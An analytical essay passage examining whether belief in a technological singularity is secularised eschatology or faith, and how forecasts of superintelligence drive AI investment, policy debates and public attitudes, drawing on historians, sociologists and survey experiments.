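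In *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age*, Hans Blumenberg (1983; first published in German in 1966) replied that progress and eschatology are different in kind. In eschatology, an event breaks into history from outside, whereas progress grows out of what people already know, as when astronomers use earlier astronomers' records to improve their predictions. As Torbidoni explains, Blumenberg thought Löwith was treating the idea as property that medieval Christianity had owned and modern thinkers had wrongly taken. He proposed instead that modern thinkers had "reoccupied" a position. Christianity had taught people to ask what history as a whole was for. When they stopped trusting its answer, they kept asking the question and stretched the modest idea of progress to answer it.

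Reoccupation describes Kurzweil well. His evidence is mostly about the price of computing, but he uses it to explain where the universe is going, and in 2005 he wrote that evolution moves towards the monotheistic idea of God without ever reaching it. The computing figures could be sound even if his conclusion about the universe isn't. Vinge's "opaque wall" is closer to eschatology, although he attributes superhuman minds to laboratory research rather than divine action. Good's argument fits neither description because it doesn't depend on a theory of history.

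### Apocalyptic AI

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci has made the most detailed comparison with AI. His *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) identifies three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism in popular books about robotics. Believers feel alienated from the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. Geraci and Robinson list ancient texts including 4 Ezra, 2 Baruch, Revelation and 1 Corinthians, in which Paul promises that the dead will rise with bodies that cannot decay. Geraci's modern examples are Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in *Mind Children* (1988) imagined a robot surgeon copying a patient's brain into a computer, layer by layer, and then discarding the body.

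Moravec's and Kurzweil's accounts closely fit the pattern of the ancient apocalypses, but they are less political. 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch date from after Rome destroyed the temple in Jerusalem, and most scholars take the beast in Revelation to stand for Roman power. The ancient writers had a political enemy. Moravec and Kurzweil also promise a new world, but their complaint is about the body, which learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies, rather than about an empire.

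People who fear AI fit the pattern less well. In a later book, excerpted in ThePrint, Geraci points out that Hollywood films about the end of the world are eschatological but not apocalyptic, because no better world follows. By that test, Good was not an apocalyptic thinker in 1998, when he expected extinction.

Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, uses a broader pattern that also covers the pessimists. It has six stages: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, researchers rescue humanity by working out how to give a superintelligence human values. But Thelot also counts scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second as a secular form of rescue. Since the pattern also fits asteroid defence, it can't be used to tell a religious fantasy from a real danger that engineers might avert.

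### Teilhard's universal mind

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, whose planetary "super brain" Hui opposes, was a Jesuit and palaeontologist who deliberately combined religion with science. He thought that technology was wrapping the earth in a layer of shared thought, which he called the noosphere, and that the process would end in the union of all minds with Christ. He called this end the Omega Point, a name the physicist Frank Tipler borrowed for his own theory that a computer at the end of the universe will resurrect the dead. In a commentary in *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012), the systems theorist Francis Heylighen notes that Tipler is a devout Catholic who takes doctrine rather literally.

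Hui objects that Teilhard's noosphere is "a convergence mistaken for Christian universal love". In Hui's view, Teilhard mistook the spread of one civilisation's way of thinking for the spread of love. Hui has good evidence, because Teilhard called the East "anti-time and anti-evolution" and described the West as the way of progress, synthesis and love. On this account, people in India or China would join the universal mind by becoming more Western.

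Teilhard held that true union makes the people in it more distinct, as a good marriage can. That may answer the worry about individuals, but it does not answer the worry about civilisations, because he expected only one side to change its view of time.

### Eschatology after ChatGPT

Despite its title, Hui's *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines* treats the comparison with religion mainly as an obstacle to understanding AI. Blumenberg argued that calling modern ideas disguised theology hides what is new about them, and Hui argues that images of the end times do the same for AI. For Hui, what is new is recursion, in which a machine uses the results of its own operations to correct itself, whereas a mechanical watch stops when one gear fails. He concludes that linking the singularity with eschatology does nothing to help people understand AI or its future.

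Hui is right that we learn nothing from the link about how the machines work. But a critic can easily find religion in a text, including Hui's own essay. He compares modern humanity to alcoholics, some of whom stop drinking only after a disaster and then "develop an intimacy with the divine". He ends by asking people to free reason from its path towards an apocalyptic end. One could call this a story of sin, crisis and conversion, but that would not be a reason to reject his advice.

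Lindsay, a political scientist, makes the comparison more mockingly in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*. He borrows the theological terms eschaton, the final event, and katechon, Paul's word for whatever holds it back. For Eliezer Yudkowsky, superintelligence is the final event, and a worldwide moratorium on large training runs would hold it back. Peter Thiel instead fears that alarm about AI and the climate will lead to a global tyranny, which he calls the Antichrist, and he looks to military rivalry and states armed with AI surveillance to prevent it. He has named both Yudkowsky and Greta Thunberg as candidates for the Antichrist. The same religious scheme therefore supports opposite policies, so recognising it does not settle the choice between a treaty and an arms race.

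Lindsay also argues that writing about AGI is contradictory, and that anything follows from a contradiction. His main example is a book in which Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie predict that AI will determine the order of the world but also call it a destabilising force. The two claims are compatible, because the authors call AI destabilising if nobody manages it. A technology can also have both effects, as when a new weapon strengthens one alliance and destabilises another.

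Lindsay puts the chance of AGI by 2041 at approximately zero. He defines AGI as one system that exceeds people at every cognitive task, and thinks computers cannot do this because they do not care about anything. This objection would not rule out Good's machine, which does not need to care.

### Whether belief in the singularity is faith

Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, turned the comparison with religion into an argument about evidence, which they expanded with Paul Bello in a chapter for Eden and colleagues. Fideism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fideism*, is the view that faith is independent of reason or even opposed to it. By "the singularity", the chapter means the arrival within a century of machines vastly more intelligent than people. Its argument runs as follows:

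1. The singularity, like the miracles in Christian creeds, is weighty, unseen and distant in time.
2. People can believe in such an event on only three bases: a valid argument whose premises are at least probable, direct perception, or faith.
3. Nobody perceives anything that makes the singularity evident.
4. The main argument for it, which Good devised and Chalmers restated, has at least one premise that is not even probable.
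5. So people who believe in the singularity do so on faith.

The authors stress that this conclusion doesn't make the singularity false.

The first premise is true, but it applies to many other predictions. A forecast that the sea will rise by half a metre by 2100 is also weighty, unseen and distant. The third premise is true of every event far in the future, so the argument depends on the second and fourth.

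The second premise leaves out people who rely on bad arguments. Kurzweil has published hundreds of pages of charts because he thinks evidence matters. If the charts don't support his conclusion, he has made a mistake, but he hasn't claimed that evidence is unnecessary. The standard for a good argument is also low. If each of the three steps in Chalmers's argument has a 60% chance given the one before, each is probable, but the chance of all three is only about 22%. By the chapter's test, someone could then rationally believe in a singularity that probably won't happen.

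The authors defend the fourth premise in several ways. They argue that human minds might perform computations that no ordinary computer can, in which case AI would never match them. This is logically possible, but it shows only that human-level AI isn't certain, and there is little evidence that brains perform such computations. They also appeal to experience. In 2011 they wrote that a sharp toddler "makes a mockery of any computing machine" in conversation. The chapter adds that no machine could write a program for a simple function from its mathematical definition as well as a mediocre novice. Vinge, whose reply follows the chapter, thought this task was already within reach. AI now writes most of the code at leading laboratories, so by the authors' own method experience counts in favour of the premise.

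Their remaining argument is that believers never explain what superhuman intelligence would consist of. They don't think speed alone is enough, and ask which functions the new machines could compute that people can't. But a clerk with a pencil, unlimited paper and unlimited time could compute every function that a laptop can, so by this standard the laptop is no improvement on the clerk. A machine that did a century's research in a year would change the world even if people could eventually have done the same work.

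Some beliefs about the singularity can still fairly be called faith. A person might have a reasonable argument that machines will surpass people, but believe without any argument that the machines will then make everyone immortal.

### Lemaître's expanding universe

In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the idea partly because it reminded him of the biblical creation. It did resemble the biblical story, but Lemaître was broadly right. Rejecting a theory because of its origin is known as the genetic fallacy, and rejecting it because it resembles something false is a similar mistake.

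Thelot makes this mistake when concluding that warnings about AI are "of less concern in the making of policy" because they resemble earlier prophecies. The essay mentions a list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world, all of which have failed. The list is a good reason to distrust people who claim to have calculated the date from scripture, but it has little bearing on whether engineers can control a particular machine, which they can investigate.

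The origins of a belief matter when the belief itself is used as evidence. If people would expect a singularity whether or not it was coming, perhaps because they were afraid of dying, the number of believers would not be evidence that it was coming. Critics have suggested a testable version of this suspicion, that forecasters tend to place the singularity just within their own lifetimes. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, the year he predicts for it. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for this pattern in a collection of AI predictions and did not find it.

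The method can also discredit the critics who use it. The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) describes how the philosopher Émile Torres moved from conservative Christianity through New Atheism to hopes for an age of intelligence, then became one of its fiercest opponents, a self-described "ardent apostate". If a religious past were enough to discredit Kurzweil's hopes, it would also discredit Torres's objections. The essay warns that scholars who try to rescue dupes usually obscure more than they reveal. Gordon's *Secularization, Genealogy, and the Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (2019) also asks what such histories of ideas can and cannot accomplish.

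### Why failed dates do not end the belief

The comparison is more useful for explaining how believers behave. The American preacher William Miller calculated from the Bible that Christ would return by 1844, and his followers settled on 22 October. When the day passed, many gave up, but some decided that the date was correct and the event had taken place in heaven. The Seventh-day Adventist Church, which now has more than 20 million members, grew out of this group.

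Dates for the singularity have failed too. The chapter by the Bringsjords and Bello notes that Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and that Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that the singularity would come in 2021. Neither man gave up the idea of an intelligence explosion, though both came to dread it. Some of the AI executives who say that the singularity has already begun, while daily life goes on much as before, sound a little like the followers who moved the event to heaven. Unlike those followers, the executives can point to machines that anyone can test.

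There is also an explanation that doesn't involve religion. Engineers have been wrong about the date of commercial fusion power for decades, but the physics of fusion is sound. Good's mechanism doesn't depend on his date either, so missing it doesn't refute the mechanism. Vinge's forecast will soon be tested, because its window closes in 2030. If superhuman intelligence has not arrived by then, his supporters should become less confident in his reasoning, and those who change only the year will look more like Miller's followers.

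The religious pattern also helps explain why predictions of superintelligence and of an end to ageing and death so often appear together, though either could come true without the other. A reader who recognises the old religious promise of a new world and a new body can ask for a separate argument for each prediction.

### A future without a past

The historian Zoltán Boldizsár Simon denies that the singularity is a story of progress, secular or religious. Comparing older and newer pictures of the future, Simon (2020) writes that modern utopias called for gradual achievement, whereas today's technological and ecological dystopias arrive as a sudden event. Simon (2018), in *History Begins in the Future*, argues that people's ideas of history, change and the future come as a package, so a new picture of the future brings a new idea of history with it. The two packages differ as follows:

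| | Progress since the Enlightenment | The singularity |
|---|---|---|
| The future | Completes something already present in the past | Brings something with no origin in the past |
| Change | Humanity develops by stages and remains itself | A new kind of being replaces the old one |
| History | One long development | A series of breaks |

Simon describes how people perceive the singularity and makes no claim about whether it will happen. In his account, it is almost the opposite of the "end of history" that Francis Fukuyama made famous in 1992. Fukuyama argued that liberal democracy was the final form of government, with no fundamental change to come. Simon objects that such theories close off the future. Fukuyama later conceded, in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), that history could not end while science continued.

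Vinge fits Simon's description well, and so does Broderick (2012), a science-fiction writer who imagined a change that was "neither Apocalypse nor Parousia [the Second Coming] but some secular mix of both". Kurzweil doesn't fit, because in his account humanity advances towards the singularity for millennia and survives it in an improved form. This is the older story of progress, with much faster change.

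Simon thinks recognising a break matters for public action. Historians who explain a new danger by tracing its origins tend to make it seem familiar. His example is the debate over whether humans began to alter the planet's climate and geology 250 years ago, with the steam engine, or thousands of years earlier, with farming or hunting. He says that telling delegates at a climate conference that the problem is 11,000 years old is hardly an adequate response to a call for immediate action.

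That is true of some histories, but others help people act. For example, people negotiating limits on AI can learn from the 1987 missile treaty. The idea of a being with "no origin and no past condition" is also misleading when applied to AI, even as a perception. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and they run on machines that companies own. Someone who thinks of a superintelligence as having no origin may forget to ask who built it and who is liable for any damage it causes.

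### Three accounts of who makes history

Critics who treat the singularity as one story also overlook disagreements among the people who tell it. In *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, Taillandier (2021) studied mainly American transhumanist sources from the 1960s onwards, on freezing the dead, nanotechnology and artificial superintelligence. She found three pictures of the posthuman future, each with a different liberal idea of who or what makes history. In the Promethean picture, it is free individuals who remake themselves. In the spontaneous picture, it is markets that put scattered knowledge in order, and in the scalar picture, it is a rational weighing of everyone's interests over the long term.

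These ideas lead to different demands. A believer in self-transformation wants the state to leave people's bodies alone, and a believer in markets doesn't want anyone to plan the outcome. Someone who weighs interests over the long term may want strict limits on dangerous research. *Cosmos-Politanism*, by Bell and Taillandier, treats transhumanism as a strand of international political thought with its own projects for reordering the world. *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* distinguishes libertarian, liberal and conservative versions, which range from utopias to warnings of catastrophe.

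Writing about the singularity contains plenty of politics, but it may still leave the public little to decide. Under all three of Taillandier's accounts, decisions can move from elected governments to private individuals, the market or whoever does the calculating. A political theory that recommends giving voters little say can still be depoliticising in Hay's sense.

### Whether a break leaves anything to decide

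The philosopher Martin Buber distinguished biblical prophets, who warned of disasters that people could avert by changing their conduct, from apocalyptic writers, who described an end that God had already fixed. Jonah, for example, prophesied that Nineveh would fall in forty days, but the city repented and God spared it. Yudkowsky's demand for a treaty follows Jonah's pattern, while Good in his last years was closer to the apocalyptic writers. A religious pattern can therefore encourage people to act or lead them to believe that the outcome is settled.

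The same is true of Simon's break. If nothing in the past determines what comes next, history has no fixed destination and people may be able to choose one. But a complete break would also leave them without reasons for choosing. If nobody could predict anything about life after superintelligence, a voter would have no basis for preferring public to private ownership of it, since either might lead to paradise or disaster. Almost the only question left would be whether to build it at all. Voters who could foresee even a little, such as that whoever owns the data centres will have great power over everyone else, could debate many more questions.

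## How expectations of a singularity shape investment and policy

Companies are building data centres partly because of what their executives and investors expect AI to become. Such forecasts can help bring about what they describe, which makes it harder to separate their truth from their effects. In 1948 the American sociologist Robert Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. His example was a sound bank that fails because its customers hear it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. Later writers call such forecasts performative.

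If enough people believe a forecast of superintelligence, laboratories will get money they would not otherwise have had, which can make the forecast more likely to come true. But belief can't make a machine intelligent if the method doesn't work.

### Promises that become requirements

Sociologists have studied how expectations sustain a technology before anyone can show that it is useful. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, point out that ventures at this stage depend on promises, since investors have to keep funding something that has no market yet. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argues that these promises turn into requirements. Engineers describe a technology as promising, and a government starts a programme to support it. Rival governments and companies respond with their own. The engineers then have to deliver what they promised, and companies that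 stay out have to explain why.

People in this chain need not believe the promise themselves, as long as they think others do. When Van Lente was studying membrane filters, one person in the field told him that the technology must be worth taking seriously because somebody from a university was now writing its history.

His example of a worldwide race is high-definition television. Japan's public broadcaster had worked on it since the 1960s, and when Japan proposed its system as a world standard in 1986, European governments and manufacturers backed a rival one. American companies then developed a digital system that made both obsolete. Viewers did get sharper pictures, as promised, but Europe had to abandon its standard after subsidising it for years. Many investors in AI could likewise be ruined even if it becomes as powerful as they hope.

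In *The Business of Expectations*, Pollock and Williams study industry analysts such as Gartner, which sells companies advice about which technologies will matter. They find that analysts are accountable for different kinds of forecast in different ways. A firm has a reason to be careful if its clients remember its mistakes, while a founder raising money for the first time may not have that reason.

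### How Moore's law became a target

Moore's law is the standard example of a technological forecast that fulfilled itself. Mollick (2006) shows that it was a series of forecasts, each replacing the last. In 1965 Gordon Moore wanted to know how to make electronic components cheaply. Putting more of them on a chip lowers the cost of each one, until defects spoil so many chips that the cost rises again. The number per chip that made each component cheapest had been doubling every year. From only five data points, Moore projected that this number would reach 65,000 by 1975.

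That forecast proved quite accurate, and in 1975 Moore changed the predicted rate to a doubling about every two years. Part of the earlier growth had come from packing circuits more cleverly, and he thought a new kind of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, would use up the remaining gains by about 1980. The new chips failed because natural background radiation disturbed them. Growth slowed at once instead of over five years, so Moore was right about the new rate but predicted too many components.

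In 1977 Robert Noyce, who had founded Intel with Moore, reprinted Moore's graph in *Science* and *Scientific American*. Moore had plotted only chips close to the limit of what manufacturers could make, and found none that qualified between 1965 and 1968. Noyce's caption left out this restriction, so readers saw nearly twenty years of unbroken growth. Mollick thinks these articles did much to establish Moore's law in the public mind.

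Historians disagree about how deliberate this was. Moore told Mollick that he doubted anybody was planning their business around the 1975 forecast. Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, describes the law as a tool Moore designed to speed up innovation, sell chips and beat competitors. Intel could keep to the pace only if other companies developed the materials and machines it needed in time, so Moore and his associates promoted the law throughout the industry and set up national and international roadmaps based on it. The accounts may apply to different decades, since a casual forecast from 1975 could have become a tool by the 1990s. Moore later called the law "something that almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress", according to Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*.

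The roadmaps solved a coordination problem. A company that makes equipment for printing circuits has to start work years before anyone buys the machine, and it will lose money if the chipmakers aren't ready to use it. A shared date gives everyone a reason to be ready at the same time. Charge-coupled memories still failed, however, although the whole industry had expected them to succeed.

Superintelligence is a worse target than Moore's law because, unlike the components on a chip, it can't be counted. But AI companies share a more practical expectation, that larger training runs will produce better models, and chipmakers and power companies use this expectation to decide what to build.

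### What governments want from a technology

In *Containing the Atom* (2009), Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim examined sociotechnical imaginaries, which are collectively held pictures of a desirable future that are tied to a technology and guide institutions. An imaginary is broader than a forecast like Moore's, which concerns what will happen and when. Jasanoff and Kim compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials saw themselves as containing a dangerous technology that might escape control, whereas South Korean governments saw nuclear power as a means of national development. South Korea's first commercial reactor was an American design, so the difference was mainly in what people wanted reactors to achieve.

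Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach's *Talking AI into Being* (2022) applied the idea to AI by comparing Chinese, American, French and German government strategies. All four governments presented AI as an inevitable upheaval and an international contest, but they hoped it would lead to quite different societies. This is good evidence for Yuk Hui's views that countries place themselves on a single time-axis and that they could use technology for different purposes. It also suggests how the story affects budgets, because a government can justify spending by pointing to a race it has called unavoidable.

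### From "if" to "then"

A possibility can shape budgets even when few people think it likely. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, explains how, using nanotechnology and plans to enhance human beings. An argument starts with "if" and grants some remote technology for the sake of discussion. It then draws a consequence that demands attention now, and by the end people are treating the technology as though it were on its way. His clearest example is about ageing:

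1. If people were ever able to stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder.
2. So anyone who doubts that research can achieve this in a relevant period of time is complicit in murder.

Nordmann accepts the first statement, but the second leaves out its condition. He also thinks ethical attention is scarce, and that people who devote it to incredible futures neglect technologies that are already changing their lives. He contrasts this with global warming, where the public first made sure the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it, instead of debating the ethics of life under water.

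The argument for racing to build superintelligence is often that if a rival could build it, the rival would dominate the world, so we have to build it first. AI Now complains that AGI overrides every other goal, which happens once people forget that a rival might not be able to build superintelligence.

A defender of preparing for a singularity can answer that people insure their houses without expecting a fire, and that a severe enough danger can justify precautions even when it is unlikely. This argument still depends on a probability, and it is sound as long as that probability is stated and defended. It fails when the imagined gain or loss is so large that any probability, however small, would justify acting, which is why Current Affairs compared talk of the singularity to Pascal's wager in 2020. Michelfelder (2011), in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines*, adds that speculation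 can bring out values and questions that people would otherwise miss.

Nordmann's judgement of which technologies were remote has not held up well. He criticised Nick Bostrom for calling it a big assumption that there would be no human-level AI by 2050. Bostrom's caution looks sensible now that AI does part of the research at leading laboratories. Nordmann also mocked a workshop's suggestion that brain implants might let paralysed patients communicate at the speed of speech by 2020. In 2023 two Californian teams reached 62 and 78 words a minute with such implants, around half the speed of conversation. Nordmann was partly right, because the implants decode attempts to speak rather than thoughts, but the forecast was far from absurd.

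His test is still useful for investors and governments because applying it means going back to the "if" and checking it against present evidence.

### The $3 trillion loop

In the AI industry, a forecast can strengthen itself in five steps:

1. Executives predict that far more capable AI is near.
2. Investors and lenders provide money, partly because they are afraid of missing it.
3. Companies spend the money on chips, buildings and electricity.
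4. Laboratories use the additional computing power to train better models.
5. The better models make the prediction more believable, and investors provide more money.

How much a forecast can raise investment depends on the strength of the feedback. Suppose each extra dollar produces enough visible progress to attract another k dollars in the next round. If k is 0.5, the first dollar leads to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, for a total of two dollars. If k is 0.9, the total is ten dollars. When k is below 1, a forecast can still multiply investment several times over, but each round is smaller than the last. The loop can continue indefinitely without some other reason to invest only if k is at least 1.

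The loop can also fail at any step. *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big* reports that two data centres in Silicon Valley were idle because local utilities couldn't supply enough electricity. More computing power may bring smaller improvements than before, and a better model can still disappoint investors who expected more.

Tom's Hardware's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (2026) puts spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft since 2023 at $1.1 trillion, with another $745 billion expected in 2026. By late October 2026, these four companies and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to Bloomberg. That total includes energy, leases of up to thirty years and some items unrelated to AI.

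Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) explains that suppliers and data-centre developers also use these commitments as security for loans, so they can build before the technology companies have paid anything. Van Lente's mechanism here takes the form of a contract, because a developer who has borrowed against a lease has to repay the bank whether or not the tenant's chief executive still expects superintelligence. The consultants Bain & Company estimate that AI would have to earn about $2 trillion a year by 2030 to pay for the construction, more than the combined 2024 revenue of Amazon, Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. This figure is not a forecast of what AI will earn.

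Most of the $3 trillion has ordinary explanations. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026) attributes the spending to competition to dominate the market for AI tools. A company can want to dominate that market if it thinks AI will be as big a business as cloud computing or online advertising. The long leases fit an expectation of steady demand better than a belief that the world is about to change beyond prediction.

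Some evidence suggests that belief in a singularity adds to total investment. Fortune (2026) notes that the money is going to a single purpose, expanding computing power for AI, rather than a mixture of bets, though fear of losing to a rival could also explain this. Fortune also reports that in February Amazon planned to spend $200 billion in 2026 and Meta up to $135 billion. Meta planned to spend less even though its chief executive talks about superintelligence much more than Amazon's does. Relative to its sales in the previous year, however, Meta planned to spend more than twice as much as Amazon. This comparison is rough because much of Amazon's revenue comes from shopping, which needs few AI chips.

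It may be impossible to attribute a fixed share of AI investment to belief in superintelligence. Imagine a data centre that costs $100 billion and will earn $90 billion from ordinary AI services. Its owners also see a 2% chance that it will help them build a superintelligence worth $1 trillion to them. That chance raises the expected return by $20 billion, to $110 billion. It accounts for less than a fifth of the total, but the owners wouldn't build the data centre without it. Belief in superintelligence can therefore explain some of the spending at the margin, including projects that ordinary revenue wouldn't justify, but it isn't needed to explain most of it.

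### Four accounts of whose story it is

Some critics trace these expectations to the people who hold them. In *The Californian Ideology* (1995), the British media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron argued that Silicon Valley combined the hippies' desire for personal freedom with the entrepreneur's faith in markets. Its believers expected computers to free everyone and make the state unnecessary. They overlooked the public money that paid for much of the early computer industry and the internet, and the poorer people who did not share in the new freedom. Barbrook and Cameron pointed to France, where the government had brought millions of people online by giving away terminals for its Minitel network.

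The essay explains well why technology executives tend to expect markets and progress to support each other. It describes their attitude to the state less well now that some announce data centres at the White House and others ask for regulation.

Andrew Davis goes further and calls the singularity a mechanism of corporate sovereignty, meaning that companies could gain the final say over how society is organised. A company is a legal person that can outlive its members, and Davis thinks executives who dream of merging with machines want to share this immortality and keep their wealth and power for good. As signs of companies escaping the state, he mentions plans for private cities and floating settlements, and barges that Google built. But Google meant the barges as showrooms and later abandoned them, the floating settlements have come to little, and AI companies still depend on governments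 for building permits and power lines. Davis is right that people should ask who would control a superintelligence, but the wish to sell software is a simpler explanation for the data centres than executives' hopes of living for ever.

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, argues that seven movements together drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The title is an acronym of their names: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians want to overcome natural limits through technology, cosmists hope for a human future in space, and longtermists give great moral weight to future generations. Gebru and Torres argue that the movements share members, funders and ideas rooted in twentieth-century eugenics. They want engineers to build systems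 with a defined purpose because, they argue, nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything.

Syed Mustafa Ali, who studies computing and race at Britain's Open University, criticised Robert Geraci's account of apocalyptic AI for leaving out race. In a 2019 article, he connected fear of extinction by machines with what he calls "White Crisis", the sense among white people that others are challenging their dominance. He reads fears that machines will rise up and rule their makers as echoes of the colonial history of the societies where those fears arose. This could help explain why some stories about AI focus on slaves and masters. But it doesn't weaken I. J. Good's argument, which would be just as strong if someone in Lagos had made it, and it is hard to reconcile with the fact that Chinese officials now voice the same fear.

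### Whether the seven movements belong together

Critics inside and outside these movements object to the TESCREAL grouping. James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh complained in 2023 that it resembles a conspiracy theory and leaves out the socialists and feminists who have shared some of these hopes. In the magazine *Asterisk*, Ozy Brennan objected that it combines groups with very different beliefs. It would include both Ray Kurzweil, who looks forward to the singularity, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants governments to forbid it. Even Grba (2025), who fiercely attacks writing about existential risk in *Insidious Imaginaries*, concedes that neither this field nor effective altruism is monolithic. In *The Technological Singularity*, Stephens (2015) finds that the idea of the singularity can both project late capitalism and mirror the classical Marxist path to utopia, so it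 doesn't belong to one political side.

The links that Gebru and Torres describe are partly real. Peter Thiel, for example, gave money to Yudkowsky's institute and was an early investor in DeepMind. But people can share donors and friends without sharing an aim, and because their label covers both sides of a dispute, it can't explain what either side does.

Grouping people broadly can also mislead researchers. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) write that Thiel, the investor Marc Andreessen and Vice President J. D. Vance helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policy. But Andreessen has called such fears a moral panic, and Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety.

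### A review of the risk literature

That error does not affect the main work of Bareis and colleagues, which reviews the assumptions behind claims that AI could threaten humanity's existence. They searched two large academic databases in September 2024, found 233 items, and kept 81 peer-reviewed papers after removing duplicates and irrelevant material. At least two of the three authors read each paper.

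Many of the papers define dangerous AI as conscious or self-aware, without showing how a machine could become either. Their definitions of AGI are vague. They often give precise probabilities, which Bareis and colleagues think make guesses look objective. Almost none of the papers discuss the chips, money, ownership or politics that any powerful AI would depend on. One exception compares an uncontrollable AI to a market economy that pursues profit above everything else.

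The last finding is the most valuable, because a paper that predicts disaster without mentioning who owns the data centres also leaves out some of the easiest ways to prevent it. But the review can't support its broader conclusion that these dangers are "wishful worries" that policymakers need not prioritise. It shows that many published arguments are weak, but a danger can be real even if most papers about it are poor. Bareis and colleagues admit that their databases do not cover all views in the field. Much technical research on AI safety appears at conferences or online, and they searched before most of the recent progress in automated research.

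Their questions for readers include whether authors or their organisations gain from drawing attention to AI. The question is sensible and applies equally to people who play down the dangers.

### Interests on every side

The debate over California's bill SB 1047 in 2024 counts against the simple theory that big companies warn about superintelligence to obtain regulation. The bill would have required safety measures for the largest models and made developers liable for some catastrophes. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised a well-known warning about extinction, helped to draft it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, Anthropic gave it cautious support, and the governor vetoed it. The episode doesn't prove that any company's warnings are sincere, since a firm may want publicity from its warnings without wanting to be liable for catastrophes.

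Warning about AI can go against a person's financial interests. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he believed this would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition. Sceptics can have money at stake too. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies that strict rules could hurt, and academics who study AI's present harms compete with safety researchers for grants and attention.

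The 2020 Current Affairs essay cited two pioneers of modern AI, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who then regarded superintelligence as a minor concern. Bengio has since become one of the best-known people to warn about it, while LeCun has remained a sceptic. LeCun worked for Facebook at the time and Bengio was a professor, but judging which of them is right still requires examining their arguments.

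### Warnings that are meant to fail

A company raising money wants its forecast to come true, but a warning of disaster is meant to prevent what it predicts, which makes the warning hard to judge afterwards. Before 2000, many computer programs stored the year as two digits, and engineers warned that these programs would fail at the new year. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. The repairs prevented many failures, but Italy and some other countries that had done much less also had few problems, so people still argue over how much of the spending was necessary. If governments restrict AI and no catastrophe follows, people will probably have the same argument about the restrictions.

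Warnings about superintelligence can also help bring it about. Yudkowsky spent two decades trying to persuade people that superintelligence was possible and extremely dangerous. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else, because he got many people interested in it and helped DeepMind get funding when few investors took the idea seriously. Altman may have been teasing an opponent, but investors who hear that a machine could take over the world also hear that it would be extraordinarily powerful.

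## Whether the narrative makes people and governments passive

Forecasts of superintelligence have probably helped AI companies raise money, but critics who call the forecasts depoliticising argue that everyone else who hears them stops trying to influence what happens. Most of the argument for this has come from quotations and plausible reasoning. Researchers can also test the claim. If the critics are right, people who hear the forecasts would worry less about the harms AI does now, be less inclined to support rules for AI companies, and be less willing to sign petitions or campaign. Public debate would also cover fewer options, with questions about how to adapt crowding out questions about what to build.

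Since 2024, researchers and campaigners have tested some of these predictions in surveys of more than 28,000 people. The surveys presented only parts of the singularity story or related material, such as headlines about human extinction, dates by which AI might take people's jobs, or a politician's speech about automation.

### Worry about present harms

The most common version of the charge is that talk of extinction distracts people from what AI is already doing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a 2025 philosophical analysis, breaks the argument into premises and questions the causal links. Critics say, for instance, that warnings of extinction brought hype and investment to generative AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT brought the investment, and the resulting pace of development made more people worry about extinction. The analysis concedes that a warning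 may distract people somewhat when it is very abstract, concerns only future systems and plays down current harms.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Another read about present dangers such as bias, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times, to keep the writing style consistent across topics.

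People who read the extinction headlines rated AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than the control group did. They did not rate its capacity to cause present harms any lower, and in the first experiment they rated it slightly higher. Participants in the final experiment thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

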